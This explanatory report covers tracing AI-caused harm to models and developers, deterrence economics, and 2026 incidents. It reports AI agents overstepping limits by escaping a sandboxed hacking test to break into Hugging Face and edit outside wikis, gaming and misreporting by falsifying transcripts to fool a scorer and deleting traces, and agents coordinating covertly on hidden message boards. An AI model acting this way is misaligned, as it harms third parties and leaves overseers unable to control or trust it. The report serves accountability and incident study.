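# Tracing AI-caused harm to its model and developer, and whether tracing deters

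## What attribution means and how it could deter harm

In AI, attribution means establishing, to a stated level of confidence, which system produced a harmful output or action and who was behind it. Examples include fraudulent messages, malicious code, and break-ins. Victims need attribution to stop ongoing harm and recover their losses, and courts need it to punish. Attribution might also deter people, who may take more care or refrain from causing harm if they expect to be identified. Most of these ideas come from two older fields, the tracing of hackers and the economics of crime.

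Several parties can be involved in what an AI system does. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The model consists of weights, which are learned numbers that determine its responses. The deployer runs the model in a product or service. The operator directs it in a particular case, and an operator who intends harm is a misuser. One company can fill all these roles, or they can be split among parties who never deal with each other. Many systems are now agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out tasks over many steps. An operator may not know what an agent is doing at a given moment.

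### The questions inside "who did it?"

In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff used a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline and identify which credentials the intruder had touched. They could not tell which model drove the agents, or whether it ran on a provider's servers or the attacker's own. Five days later OpenAI announced that the models were its own and that it had been testing their hacking ability (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*).

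Investigators of ordinary hacking face the same problem. Herbert Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, separates attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible. In his invented example, an attack on a US Defense Department computer comes through the home computer of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas. The man who launched it is in Greece, holds Chinese citizenship and belongs to a Russian crime group whose head is a close friend of a Russian security officer. Tracing the traffic leads to Arkansas and perhaps to Greece. Whether to blame the gang, China, Greece or Russia is a legal and political judgement that more technical evidence will not settle. Clark and Landau similarly object that the phrase "the attribution problem" combines several problems.

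Investigators do not have to establish these levels in order. Lin recounts that in 2013 the security firm Mandiant tied a long espionage campaign to a specific Chinese army unit with high confidence, but was far less sure of the real names of the individuals involved.

AI adds the model as a further level of attribution. Knowing which model was used reveals little about who operated it, because thousands of unconnected people may be using it on the same day. The model usually identifies the developer, but that inference fails when someone has copied or modified another organisation's weights.

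Attribution also involves judging intent. Lin notes that attribution usually becomes a concern only once investigators suspect foul play, and that distinguishing malice from accident is part of attribution. For example, network records may show that an employee's computer deleted a file, but an outsider may have tricked her into it. With AI agents, unintended harm matters as much as malice, because an agent can do serious damage that nobody wanted. A user who orders a break-in intends the harm. A developer that skips a precaution any sensible developer would have taken is careless. If the precautions were reasonable and failed anyway, the harm is an accident. The computer traces may look identical in all these cases, so investigators also have to learn about the instructions, warnings and safeguards.

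### Evidence and who holds it

How easily harm can be traced depends largely on how the model runs. Users reach a hosted model only through its provider's servers, so the provider can keep logs of accounts, prompts, outputs and the agent's use of tools. These logs can tie a harmful action to a particular model, account and minute, but a victim needs the provider's cooperation or a court order to see them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it themselves. Its developer does not see how they use it, and the operator, or whoever rents computing power to the operator, holds any logs.

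The victim, internet providers and cloud companies hold network traces, such as the internet addresses an attack came from. These traces exist for both sorts of model, but they identify only machines. Lin points out that an internet provider may keep its address records only briefly or share one address among many customers.

A fingerprint is a feature of a model's weights or behaviour that investigators can use to recognise the model or a copy of it. Anyone who can query a model can look for a behavioural fingerprint, but they need a reference sample to compare it with. Lin makes the same point about human fingerprints and typing rhythms. Without a database that links the pattern to a name, an investigator can say only that the same individual struck twice. Outsiders investigating an attack by an unreleased model would have the same problem, because they have no reference sample.

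A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that software adds to output during generation. The company that inserts the watermark usually also controls the detector, though it may share or publish that tool. People who run an open-weight model themselves can often generate text without the watermark. Comparing two models' weights can reveal that one descends from the other. Any researcher can make this comparison for two open-weight models, but normally only the developer has access to a hosted model's weights.

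The most revealing evidence about a hosted model often belongs to a company that has reasons not to disclose it. In July 2026, Hugging Face had the victim's half of the record, and OpenAI supplied the model's name.

### How much proof is enough

Lin argues that the confidence an accuser needs depends on what they plan to do next. Banning an account needs the least, because a provider acts on its own judgement under its own terms and can easily reverse a mistake. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. The grounds for these bans include breaches of the company's rules on supported regions, so the figure doesn't measure how many people did harm. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 successful appeals.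 About 4% of appeals succeeded, but there were only about three appeals for every hundred bans. Many people with a banned account will open another or give up instead of appealing, so the true error rate could be well above or below either figure.

There is no agreed threshold of evidence for a public accusation. US intelligence agencies attach high, moderate or low confidence to their judgements, and acknowledge in their own guidelines that a high-confidence judgement may still be wrong. *The Law & Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* proposes that international law should require states to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check an accusation, and criticises the United States, the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands for blocking such standards. Lin observes that private security firms that make accusations gain publicity from fast, dramatic reports, and that no independent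 body checks them. An AI developer that reports on its own misusers has a similar interest, and outsiders can rarely inspect its logs.

Courts have fixed standards. In an American civil case, the claimant must persuade the jury that the claim is "more probably true than not true", in the words of the Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, and must separately satisfy the rules on causation. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and the court may exclude evidence that investigators gathered improperly. Neither rule applies to a government considering a response on national security grounds. Lin describes the government's test as reasonableness given everything known, and officials may have to act on moderate or even low confidence.

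### The deterrence chain

Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an act by making the expected penalty exceed the expected gain. The classic treatment is by the economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumed that people offend when they expect more from the offence than from other uses of their time and resources. Write Y for the gain from an offence, p for the probability of conviction, f for the punishment in money terms and U for the value the person puts on an outcome. The expected value of offending is then

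pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

For somebody indifferent to risk this comes down to Y − pf, and only the product of p and f matters.

For harm that involves AI it is useful to split p into its parts:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of correct attribution × chance of punishment × size of penalty.

Each chance assumes that the step before it succeeded. Suppose that someone notices the harm half the time, that investigators then name the right source with probability 0.4, and that punishment follows a correct finding with probability 0.25. The chance of punishment is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05, so a $10 million penalty has an expected value of $500,000, which would not deter someone who stands to gain $600,000. Flawless attribution would raise the expected penalty to at most $1.25 million, because the other two probabilities would stay the same. If nobody ever imposes a penalty,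 the expected penalty is zero even with flawless attribution.

Becker concluded that, in the risk-neutral case, a government could save money by catching very few offenders and punishing them enormously, because catching people is expensive and large fines are cheap. The evidence on crime gives little support to that policy. Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes from a review of the research that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of punishment. California's "three strikes" law threatened some repeat offenders with 25 years or more in prison, but their arrest rates were only about 20% lower than those of a comparable group. In Florida, offending did not fall detectably at 18, when much harsher adult penalties begin. In a randomised trial, however, the imminent threat of even a short jail term was a powerful incentive to pay overdue fines. Chalfin and McCrary (2017),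 in *Criminal Deterrence*, also found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and far less evidence that it responds to severity.

This favours spending on detection and tracing over raising penalties further, but the research mostly concerns individuals and street crime, and a company with a legal department may behave more like Becker's calculating offender. Nagin also warns that equal improvements at different links may not deter equally, and that the certainty of being caught deters only if something unpleasant follows.

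### When the wrong party takes the blame

The chain so far omits the risk that a careful developer is wrongly penalized. A developer's incentive to take care should depend on how much doing so reduces its expected penalty. If a careless developer still expects a penalty of $0.5 million, and a careful one runs a 2% risk of a wrongful $10 million penalty, the careful developer's expected penalty is $0.2 million. Taking care then saves only $0.3 million, so a $0.4 million safeguard that would be worth buying if only careless developers were penalized is no longer worth it.

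Henrik Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, gives a general formula for deterrence. If a guilty party escapes punishment with probability ε₁, an innocent one is punished with probability ε₂, and the penalty is s, the incentive to behave is (1 − ε₁ − ε₂)s. Both errors weaken it equally. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) describe this as the standard theory and show that the two effects are no longer equal when people dislike risk.

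Lando's own point is that the formula covers mistakes about the act, such as a court finding carelessness where there was none, and fails for mistakes about identity. Imagine a faulty test that pins a rival's incident on developer A. A runs that risk, ε₃, whether or not it is careful with its own models. The risk therefore appears on both sides and cancels:

[(1 − ε₁)s + ε₃s] − ε₃s = (1 − ε₁)s.

Naming the wrong model is unjust, but on this argument it does not directly make carelessness more attractive. *The Effect of Type-1 Error on Deterrence*, a later working paper by Lando and Murat Mungan, disputes the standard view for mistakes about the act as well.

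The objection is sound within limits, and it narrows the claim that false attribution weakens deterrence to a mostly indirect effect. A wrong name can end the search for the right one, which lowers the chance of correct attribution. Lando estimates that this effect is small. Even if wrongful convictions equalled 10% of all offences, and 30% of those cases would otherwise have led to the real offender, the expected sanction would fall by only about three percentage points. A poor tracing test could produce a much larger share of wrong names. Lando also makes an exception for framing. An attacker who can plant another model's traces has a way to escape, and game theorists have modelled attackers who strike because they expect the victim to blame somebody else. Fear of false accusation also works in the other direction, because it gives developers a reason to keep good logs. Lin notes that an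 institution that monitors its own network may be able to show that an attack did not come from there.

The chance of matching an innocent model rises quickly with the number of models investigators test. If a test wrongly matches 1% of innocent models and its errors are independent, running it on 99 innocent models has about a 63% chance of producing at least one false match (1 − 0.99^99). If the pool also includes the true source, the test always recognises it, and all 100 models were equally suspect beforehand, a model that matches has only about a 50% chance of being the source. That might barely meet the civil standard of proof, and it falls far short of the criminal one. If the true source is missing from the pool, as an unreleased model would be, every match is false.

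If a second, independent piece of evidence also has a 1% false-match rate, the chance that any of the 99 innocent models passes both tests falls to about 1%. Lin compares this to several radars that each report a faint target in the same place, and adds that the radars must be independent. Two fingerprint tests on the same paragraph may well share their errors, but a fingerprint and a provider's log are much less likely to.

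### Developers and anonymous misusers

A developer has a name, assets a court can reach, and customers who can leave, so being identified can hurt it even without a court case. Nagin observes that informal consequences, such as lost standing, may far exceed the formal penalty and may follow from the arrest alone. In the chain, such consequences don't depend on the punishment link. With the same numbers as before, a $10 million loss of business after a correct public attribution counts as 0.5 × 0.4 × $10 million, or $2 million, four times as much as a court penalty of the same size. A false accusation can also cause losses without a court penalty, since customers can leave before there is a verdict.

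Two things weaken deterrence for developers. They hold much of the evidence, and the harm they cause will more often come from carelessness than from malice. Carelessness only raises the chance of an incident, which reduces the expected penalty further. If skipping a safeguard raises that chance by ten percentage points, managers deciding whether to pay for the safeguard would count only $50,000 of the $0.5 million expected penalty for an incident.

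With an anonymous misuser, the obstacle comes later in the chain, at punishment. Suppose the person lives where no court will act and the chance of punishment drops from 0.25 to 0.01. The expected cost of the $10 million penalty is then $20,000, and perfect attribution raises it only to $50,000. Even that overstates the deterrent, because few individuals have $10 million to lose. A ban deters little too, because the person can easily open a new account. A hosted provider that recognises the person behind the new account can still cut off access, which prevents some harm whether or not the person fears a penalty. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this once the weights are on the misuser's own machine.

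## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and on public wikis, 2026

Between May and July 2026, two groups of OpenAI's agents acted on other organisations' websites in ways OpenAI had not intended. One group broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI identified those agents as its own. The other group traded answers to test questions on a disused German wiki. Outside researchers inferred from public traces that those agents were OpenAI's, and OpenAI confirmed this only after the researchers had published.

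### What Hugging Face could establish alone

OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. During the test, the agents broke out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems, looking for ways to cheat.

Hugging Face's staff had an unusually full record of the attack. Their technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents worked from a program they had hijacked, which somebody else was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. Much of the record came from the agents' side, because Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from the hijacked program while expelling them and matched these against its own platform's logs. The staff would have had far less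 evidence if the agents had cleaned up after themselves more thoroughly.

By 16 July, Hugging Face had concluded from this evidence that an autonomous agent system had run the whole campaign, and that the system seemed to be built on software for security research. Both judgements were right. The number of actions pointed to a machine, and the tools suggested a research project. It was harder to tell which model was involved, because many models can write much the same commands.

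Tracing the traffic would have led to the wrong people. It would have led next to Modal's customer, who had no part in the attack, like the woman in Arkansas in Lin's example. OpenAI (2026) later counted four accounts on four outside services that the agents had entered with leaked credentials. The agents relayed traffic through one account and stored data in another, so the owners of those two could easily have looked like suspects.

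Schneier expects that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it could not rule out that such a model was responsible. It wisely named no suspect, because a public accusation against a foreign company would have been hard to take back four or five days later.

### How OpenAI found its own agents

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives this sequence:

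| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags network scanning inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that someone has gained administrator control of an internal server for software packages. It takes the server offline, and resumes hacking tests on 7 July. |
| 8 July | Agents in the new tests reach the public internet. |
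| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without naming a model. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual account activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff link it to an ExploitGym run but see no connection with Hugging Face. |
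| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contact Hugging Face, which has already replaced two of the credentials. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models carried out the attack. |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts the first contact on 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. The difference in dates matters little.

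The credentials linked the two companies' investigations. OpenAI had found them in its agents' files, and Hugging Face had replaced two of them because an intruder had taken them. In its report, OpenAI says only that this raised the possibility that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then added two more matches from its own investigation: the network name of OpenAI's package server, and the account on the outside service where the agents kept their files.

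Somebody else could perhaps have produced those matches in Hugging Face's records to frame OpenAI. The agents got into the storage account with a credential that had already leaked, so others could have used it too. Some of the Hugging Face credentials the agents used had also leaked, and anyone who knows a server's name can type it into a command. But a forger would also have had to plant matching evidence inside OpenAI's research systems, where staff had watched the activity come from an ExploitGym run. Hugging Face's records showed that the two incidents were the same one, but the link to a developer depended on OpenAI's records.

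OpenAI held that half throughout, which makes the query of 17 July striking. Three weeks earlier, its staff had seen its agents scanning the internal network and had let the run continue. The report acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents did not appreciate that the agents were communicating with one another. The alert of 19 July was partly luck, because it came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the report describes as separate from the events at Hugging Face. Without that alert, the company might have taken much longer to search its logs, since even complete logs are useful only once somebody has a reason to search them.

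### Dividing the blame between two models

In its first announcement, OpenAI named the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later the company added that the second model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. By August it was describing the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, with training that emphasised persistence and working with other agents.

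According to the technical report, the prototype's agents carried out the main chain of compromise, from reading files on Hugging Face's production machines to entering its private code repositories and internal messaging. All the agents together ran code on 41 production machines. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents played a smaller part. One repeated an attack that others had already developed, ran code on a production machine and obtained temporary credentials, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to go further. Another read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset, and a third copied a small part of a private dataset into a public one.

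These Sol agents ran with reduced safeguards and without the classifiers that screen customers' requests. GPT-5.6 Sol did take part in hacking Hugging Face, but an ordinary customer might not have been able to get the same behaviour from it. Attribution to a model therefore has to include the configuration it ran in, which only OpenAI knew in this case.

Hugging Face could hardly have made this division itself. Agents running on both models shared credentials, tools and techniques through a message board, so a given command might have come from either model. Nobody outside OpenAI had a sample of the prototype's behaviour for comparison, or is likely to get one, because OpenAI stopped running the prototype on 25 July and moved its weights into restricted storage.

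### What the transcripts added

OpenAI let three outside researchers read the agents' records. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days on OpenAI's premises, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board.

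The researchers could use these to count the attackers. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face had seen only many short-lived machines. The researchers could also match particular steps to particular runs. One agent posted working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and a different one first ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers the following afternoon.

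The transcripts also changed the account of the agents' motive. Hugging Face had inferred from its logs that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI said the same in its announcement of 21 July. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had received tasks that were impossible by mistake. They had already found a way to produce the right answer without doing the hacking, but believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had apparently never built such a check.

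No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase joined in quickly, although their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. If any person was at fault, the fault lies in how OpenAI designed, isolated and monitored the tests, and a victim's network logs contain almost no evidence about that.

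The agents researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, an agent had made one command look like another. All of the falsification they saw was small in scale and meant to fool the scorer. The researchers could tell what the agents were doing because the agents had not altered their recorded reasoning. A more careful agent might alter that too, so a log is much better evidence if the agent cannot write to it.

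The investigation also had limits. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published text. The researchers state that the unexplained redactions did not matter to their conclusions. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they say these agents were often unreliable. They accepted API credits but no payment. They write that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting in outsiders, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), David Krueger of the University of Montreal makes a similar point, that evaluators who depend on a company for access have to consider how hard they can press it.

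These objections barely weaken the basic attribution, because OpenAI had already admitted that the agents were its own and gained nothing by inflating their number. The objections matter more for completeness. Investigators who see only the dates and systems that a developer selects can't say what happened outside them. In this case, another group of OpenAI's agents had been active on a German wiki until a few days before the review period began.

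### Four strands of evidence on the wiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki on 4 September by Sydney Von Arx and three others, describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents. Most were on DSE Wiki, a 25-year-old programming site that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. The four co-authors think OpenAI had given the agents timed questions to look up on the web and had allowed them to read pages but not write to them. The agents found a way to write anyway, making their first successful edit on 24 May. Activity jumped on 16 June, when they began messaging one another directly.

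The researchers had no access to OpenAI's records. They used the wiki's public edit history and visitor logs, which anyone could check, and published the data.

Roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", Nolan reports. These names are the most obvious evidence of a link to OpenAI, but they prove little on their own, because anybody can type any name into an open wiki, and collusion.wiki documents the agents impersonating the site's moderators. The effort involved counts against a hoax. A hoaxer would have had to write thousands of messages about dull lookup tasks on a site that almost nobody read, and then tell no one. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* dates the discovery to late August, two months after the posts stopped.

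The network addresses help somewhat more. About 98.5% of the nearly 17,000 agent edits on DSE Wiki came from Microsoft Azure, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. OpenAI often uses Azure, but so do many other companies, and anyone with a payment card can rent a machine there. If a quarter of other developers' agents able to do this ran on Azure, and OpenAI's almost always did, the addresses would raise the odds that the agents were OpenAI's about fourfold. That is useful to somebody who already suspects OpenAI, but far too weak to single it out from everyone else. A hoaxer could also have produced both the names and the addresses by renting Azure machines and choosing the account names, so the addresses are not much of a check on the names.

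The visitor log is better evidence. Addresses that the paper links to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. The agents had edited on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped abruptly on 22 June and returned only on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, 33 OpenAI-related addresses visited.

Faking those visits would have been difficult. A web server sends its pages back to the visitor's address, so a hoaxer would have needed to control machines on OpenAI's network or alter the wiki's log. If OpenAI's staff had visited only because somebody told them that strange accounts were using the company's name, the posts should have carried on, because OpenAI could switch off only agents that it controlled. Instead, the posts ended the day after the first visit. If they had been due to end on a random day in a 30-day period, they would have had only about a 3% chance of ending that day. The agents' run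 may have finished before staff came to check the results, but in that case too the agents were OpenAI's. The moderators' deletion of pages does not explain the silence very well either, because an agent that noticed the deletions on 19 June responded by making a backup page, with a name beginning "ZZZ" so that a moderator working through the alphabet would reach it last.

That name is a further, smaller clue, because messages on the internal board that the Hugging Face attackers used in July often began with "zz". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, thinks the prefix came from the wiki. METR and Redwood published examples of these messages only on 26 August, so a hoaxer writing in June could not have copied them. But putting z at the start of a file name to move it down a list is an old trick, and two unrelated groups of agents could each have thought of it. Von Arx et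 al. believe that the wiki agents and the Hugging Face attackers were distinct groups, despite this similarity.

The public evidence made OpenAI by far the most likely source before the company had admitted anything. The timing of the visits was the strongest part of that evidence. Together, the evidence would probably have met the civil standard of proof, at least on whose agents they were. A court would have wanted to know how the addresses were identified as OpenAI's, since the argument depends on it.

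The fourth piece of evidence is OpenAI's own acknowledgement. When the findings came out, a spokesperson would not say whether the agents were OpenAI's, according to TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026). By the next day the company had confirmed its role. Nobody else could have forged that statement, and OpenAI had no reason to take responsibility for another company's agents. However, it confirmed its role only in the incident as a whole, which doesn't prove that its agents wrote each of the 18,000 posts.

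OpenAI did not say in its statement when it knew about the wiki. Nolan relays a Reuters report in which unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet; OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Mowshowitz infers from the visitor log that OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack. The log supports that inference for whoever was visiting in June, but it can't show whether the company's leaders knew then. The European Commission later confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when it arrived.

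OpenAI said it had regarded the wiki incident as a case of misalignment, meaning that a system had failed to follow its developers' intentions, and as similar to cases it had already shared. It had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) reports. The distinction is partly reasonable, because the wiki agents were mostly a nuisance. But it meant that OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack the day after it found the link, while the public learned of the wiki incident from people outside the company, more than two months after the posts stopped.

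The wiki evidence links the posts to OpenAI but does not show which model wrote them or whether the agents were in training or in a test. OpenAI has the agents' reasoning, which would probably settle both points.

### Payloads left on public links

A second group of outsiders found that much of the code and data from the Hugging Face attack was publicly accessible. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September by Alex Forman and seven co-authors, describes more than 80,000 pieces of this material that they reassembled from a link-shortening service. Three of them run a startup, Parse, whose product the wiki agents had tried to use in June. While looking into that, they found a dozen short links that held fragments of a script for exploring Hugging Face's internal network. They then scanned millions of the service's links from the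 period of the attack.

The dataset is convincing because Hugging Face compared it with unpublished material from its own investigation and confirmed that the two matched. The payloads also contained Hugging Face credentials, which the company said it had since revoked. A forger would have needed the attacker's files or Hugging Face's. A script that mentions Hugging Face and the package server software OpenAI used is weak evidence by itself, because anyone can create short links and by September much about the attack was public, including the software's name.

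That match ties the payloads to the attack, but their only independent link to OpenAI is some references to the company's internal server. The rest of the attribution to OpenAI relies on the company's earlier admission. The payloads alone also don't show which of the two models wrote a given script.

Hugging Face said that it already had copies of the payloads but had not known about this list of links. The links had stayed public for more than two months. Because they were on a service that neither company owned, outsiders could use them to check part of the official account without asking permission. They also added details relevant to culpability, such as agents ignoring clear signs that the data they were taking was sensitive and trying to delete traces of their work. The researchers informed Hugging Face on 21 September and OpenAI three days later.

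### Sites that nobody could assign

Within hours of the wiki report's publication, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave its data to an AI agent and told it to search other sites for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that an online group called Swarmchasers, to which Wiedermann-Möller belongs, found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Most of the finds were only a handful of posts, and nobody has independently confirmed much of it. For most of the new sites, the volunteers could not say which company was running the agents.

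Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents made close to 30 edits to a high-school chemistry teacher's wiki between May and July, leaving links to help one another. On simple text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages about a question on Iowa cancer statistics. Researchers traced those messages to the same group of agents they had linked to the German wiki.

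Wiedermann-Möller's matching of names and phrases is a form of behavioural fingerprinting and has the same weaknesses. Agents operated by different organisations may write alike because they run on the same model or are attempting the same public test. A search for particular phrases also finds only posts that resemble the original ones, so each new find looks like confirmation. After the data became public on 4 September, anyone could imitate it, so a post that a website's own records date to May or June is much harder to dismiss than one found in mid-September without a reliable date.

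One finding shows how an innocent person might be blamed for an agent's actions. The researcher Kenneth DeGraff found agents collecting access keys that people had left exposed online, and using them to query a public FBI website of crime statistics. The researchers stress that the agents did not hack a private FBI database. An access key identifies the person who registered it, so an investigator with only the FBI's records could have concluded that the key's owner had made the queries. DeGraff could tell otherwise because the agents had also written the queries, with one user's key, into a public log of visits to a Vanderbilt University web page.

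## Hackers who used Claude, DeepSeek and other models

Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter about computer security, keeps a public list of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI. On 17 November 2026 the list, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), included 289 attacks going back to January 2023. Published reports named the model in 119 of them. For the other 170, someone had concluded that AI was involved but had not identified the model or had not disclosed it.

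Each entry is graded only on the evidence that the attackers used AI. For the 146 "confirmed" entries, there is direct evidence, such as provider logs or recovered prompts, from the provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator. For the 110 "strong" entries, a credible firm has inferred AI use from what the attackers left behind, such as code comments that look machine-written. The other 33 are "suspected", and some of those depend on an attacker's own boast. Even a confirmed entry may not identify the model or the attacker. The list also includes frauds such as phone calls in a cloned voice, and a victim who has only heard a voice has little chance of learning what software produced it.

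The list contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and 201 of the entries have a single independent publisher. Providers report the misuse they see on their own servers, so the list over-represents hosted models from companies that publish such reports. For example, all five entries for February 2024 describe state-linked groups' use of ChatGPT, which OpenAI and Microsoft announced together. A hacker who runs an open-weight model at home will usually appear in the list only after making a mistake. Investigators could therefore probably name the model in fewer than 41% of all attacks, including unreported ones. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) also warns that some incidents are missing and some entries are wrong.

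### What Anthropic saw, and what it published

In the best-known case, Anthropic noticed from its logs in mid-September 2025 that somebody was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and informed the authorities and affected organisations.

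Some of these claims have much better support than others. There is hardly any doubt about the model, because the requests arrived at Anthropic's own servers. At peak the accounts sent several requests per second, far faster than a person could type, which is good evidence of automation. Anthropic estimated from its records of these requests that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but nobody outside the company can repeat that analysis. The report gives no basis for the link to the Chinese state. Sign-up details, working hours and the choice of targets could all have pointed to China, but Anthropic doesn't say which of them, if any, it relied on. It could not have relied much on distinctive malware, a common clue in older cases, because the group mostly used open-source tools that anyone can download.

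Security researchers complained about this within days. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed to the complete lack of "indicators of compromise", traces such as internet addresses and file signatures that help others look for the same intruder. Without them, a company could not check its own network for GTG-1002, and rival investigators could not compare the group with ones they already knew. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold these details, since they can expose victims or show attackers what gave them away. It also says it shared information privately, but the public cannot use that information to test the accusation.

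Anthropic later partly met the complaint in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which lists internet addresses and domains for several groups. It also calls the 2025 operation "a suspected state-sponsored campaign", which is more cautious than the original wording.

Others have been less cautious. Logan Graham of Anthropic testified about the attack to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives in December 2025. *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Lee's account of the hearing, puts the number of American targets at about 30, whereas Anthropic's report described targets in several countries. Anthropic may well be right to link the attack to a state, because its investigators saw far more than they published. The public still has only the company's word for it, which is enough to justify closing accounts but would be a poor basis for sanctions.

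### From an account to a person

Provider logs can sometimes reveal a lot about the operator. Anthropic's September report traces one group, GTG-10007, to the Chinese city of Changsha and identifies two members as undergraduates, without publishing their names. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. It is still unclear whom they worked for. Their automated tools collected material that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, but the operators did hands-on hacking only against victims inside China, which is odd for a foreign espionage unit.

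Anthropic says its attribution for a Russian-speaking group that targeted Ukrainian officials and drone makers is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Readers can at least consult that reporting. Users also reveal who they are. The people behind three Iranian propaganda operations used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their location from Anthropic, but then repeatedly told Claude where they worked.

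Investigators used to suspect a state when an attack took unusual skill, but AI has weakened that clue. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled users used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques hardly distinguishes a beginner from a professional.

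Stolen API keys are a more direct problem for tracing. An API key is a secret code that lets a program use a provider's model, with the use billed to the key's owner. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks entirely on stolen keys, mixing malicious requests with the owners' normal traffic. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In both cases the account records led to innocent customers, as the access key did in the FBI queries, but Anthropic noticed that someone else was using the customers' keys.

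### Attackers who left their servers open

Outsiders can sometimes learn which models attackers used from the attackers' own systems. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described four hacking groups that had used AI agents between May and August. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED story, reports that all four had left their AI systems open to access on web servers, so CrowdStrike could see which models they ran. Most were versions of Claude, and some were from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

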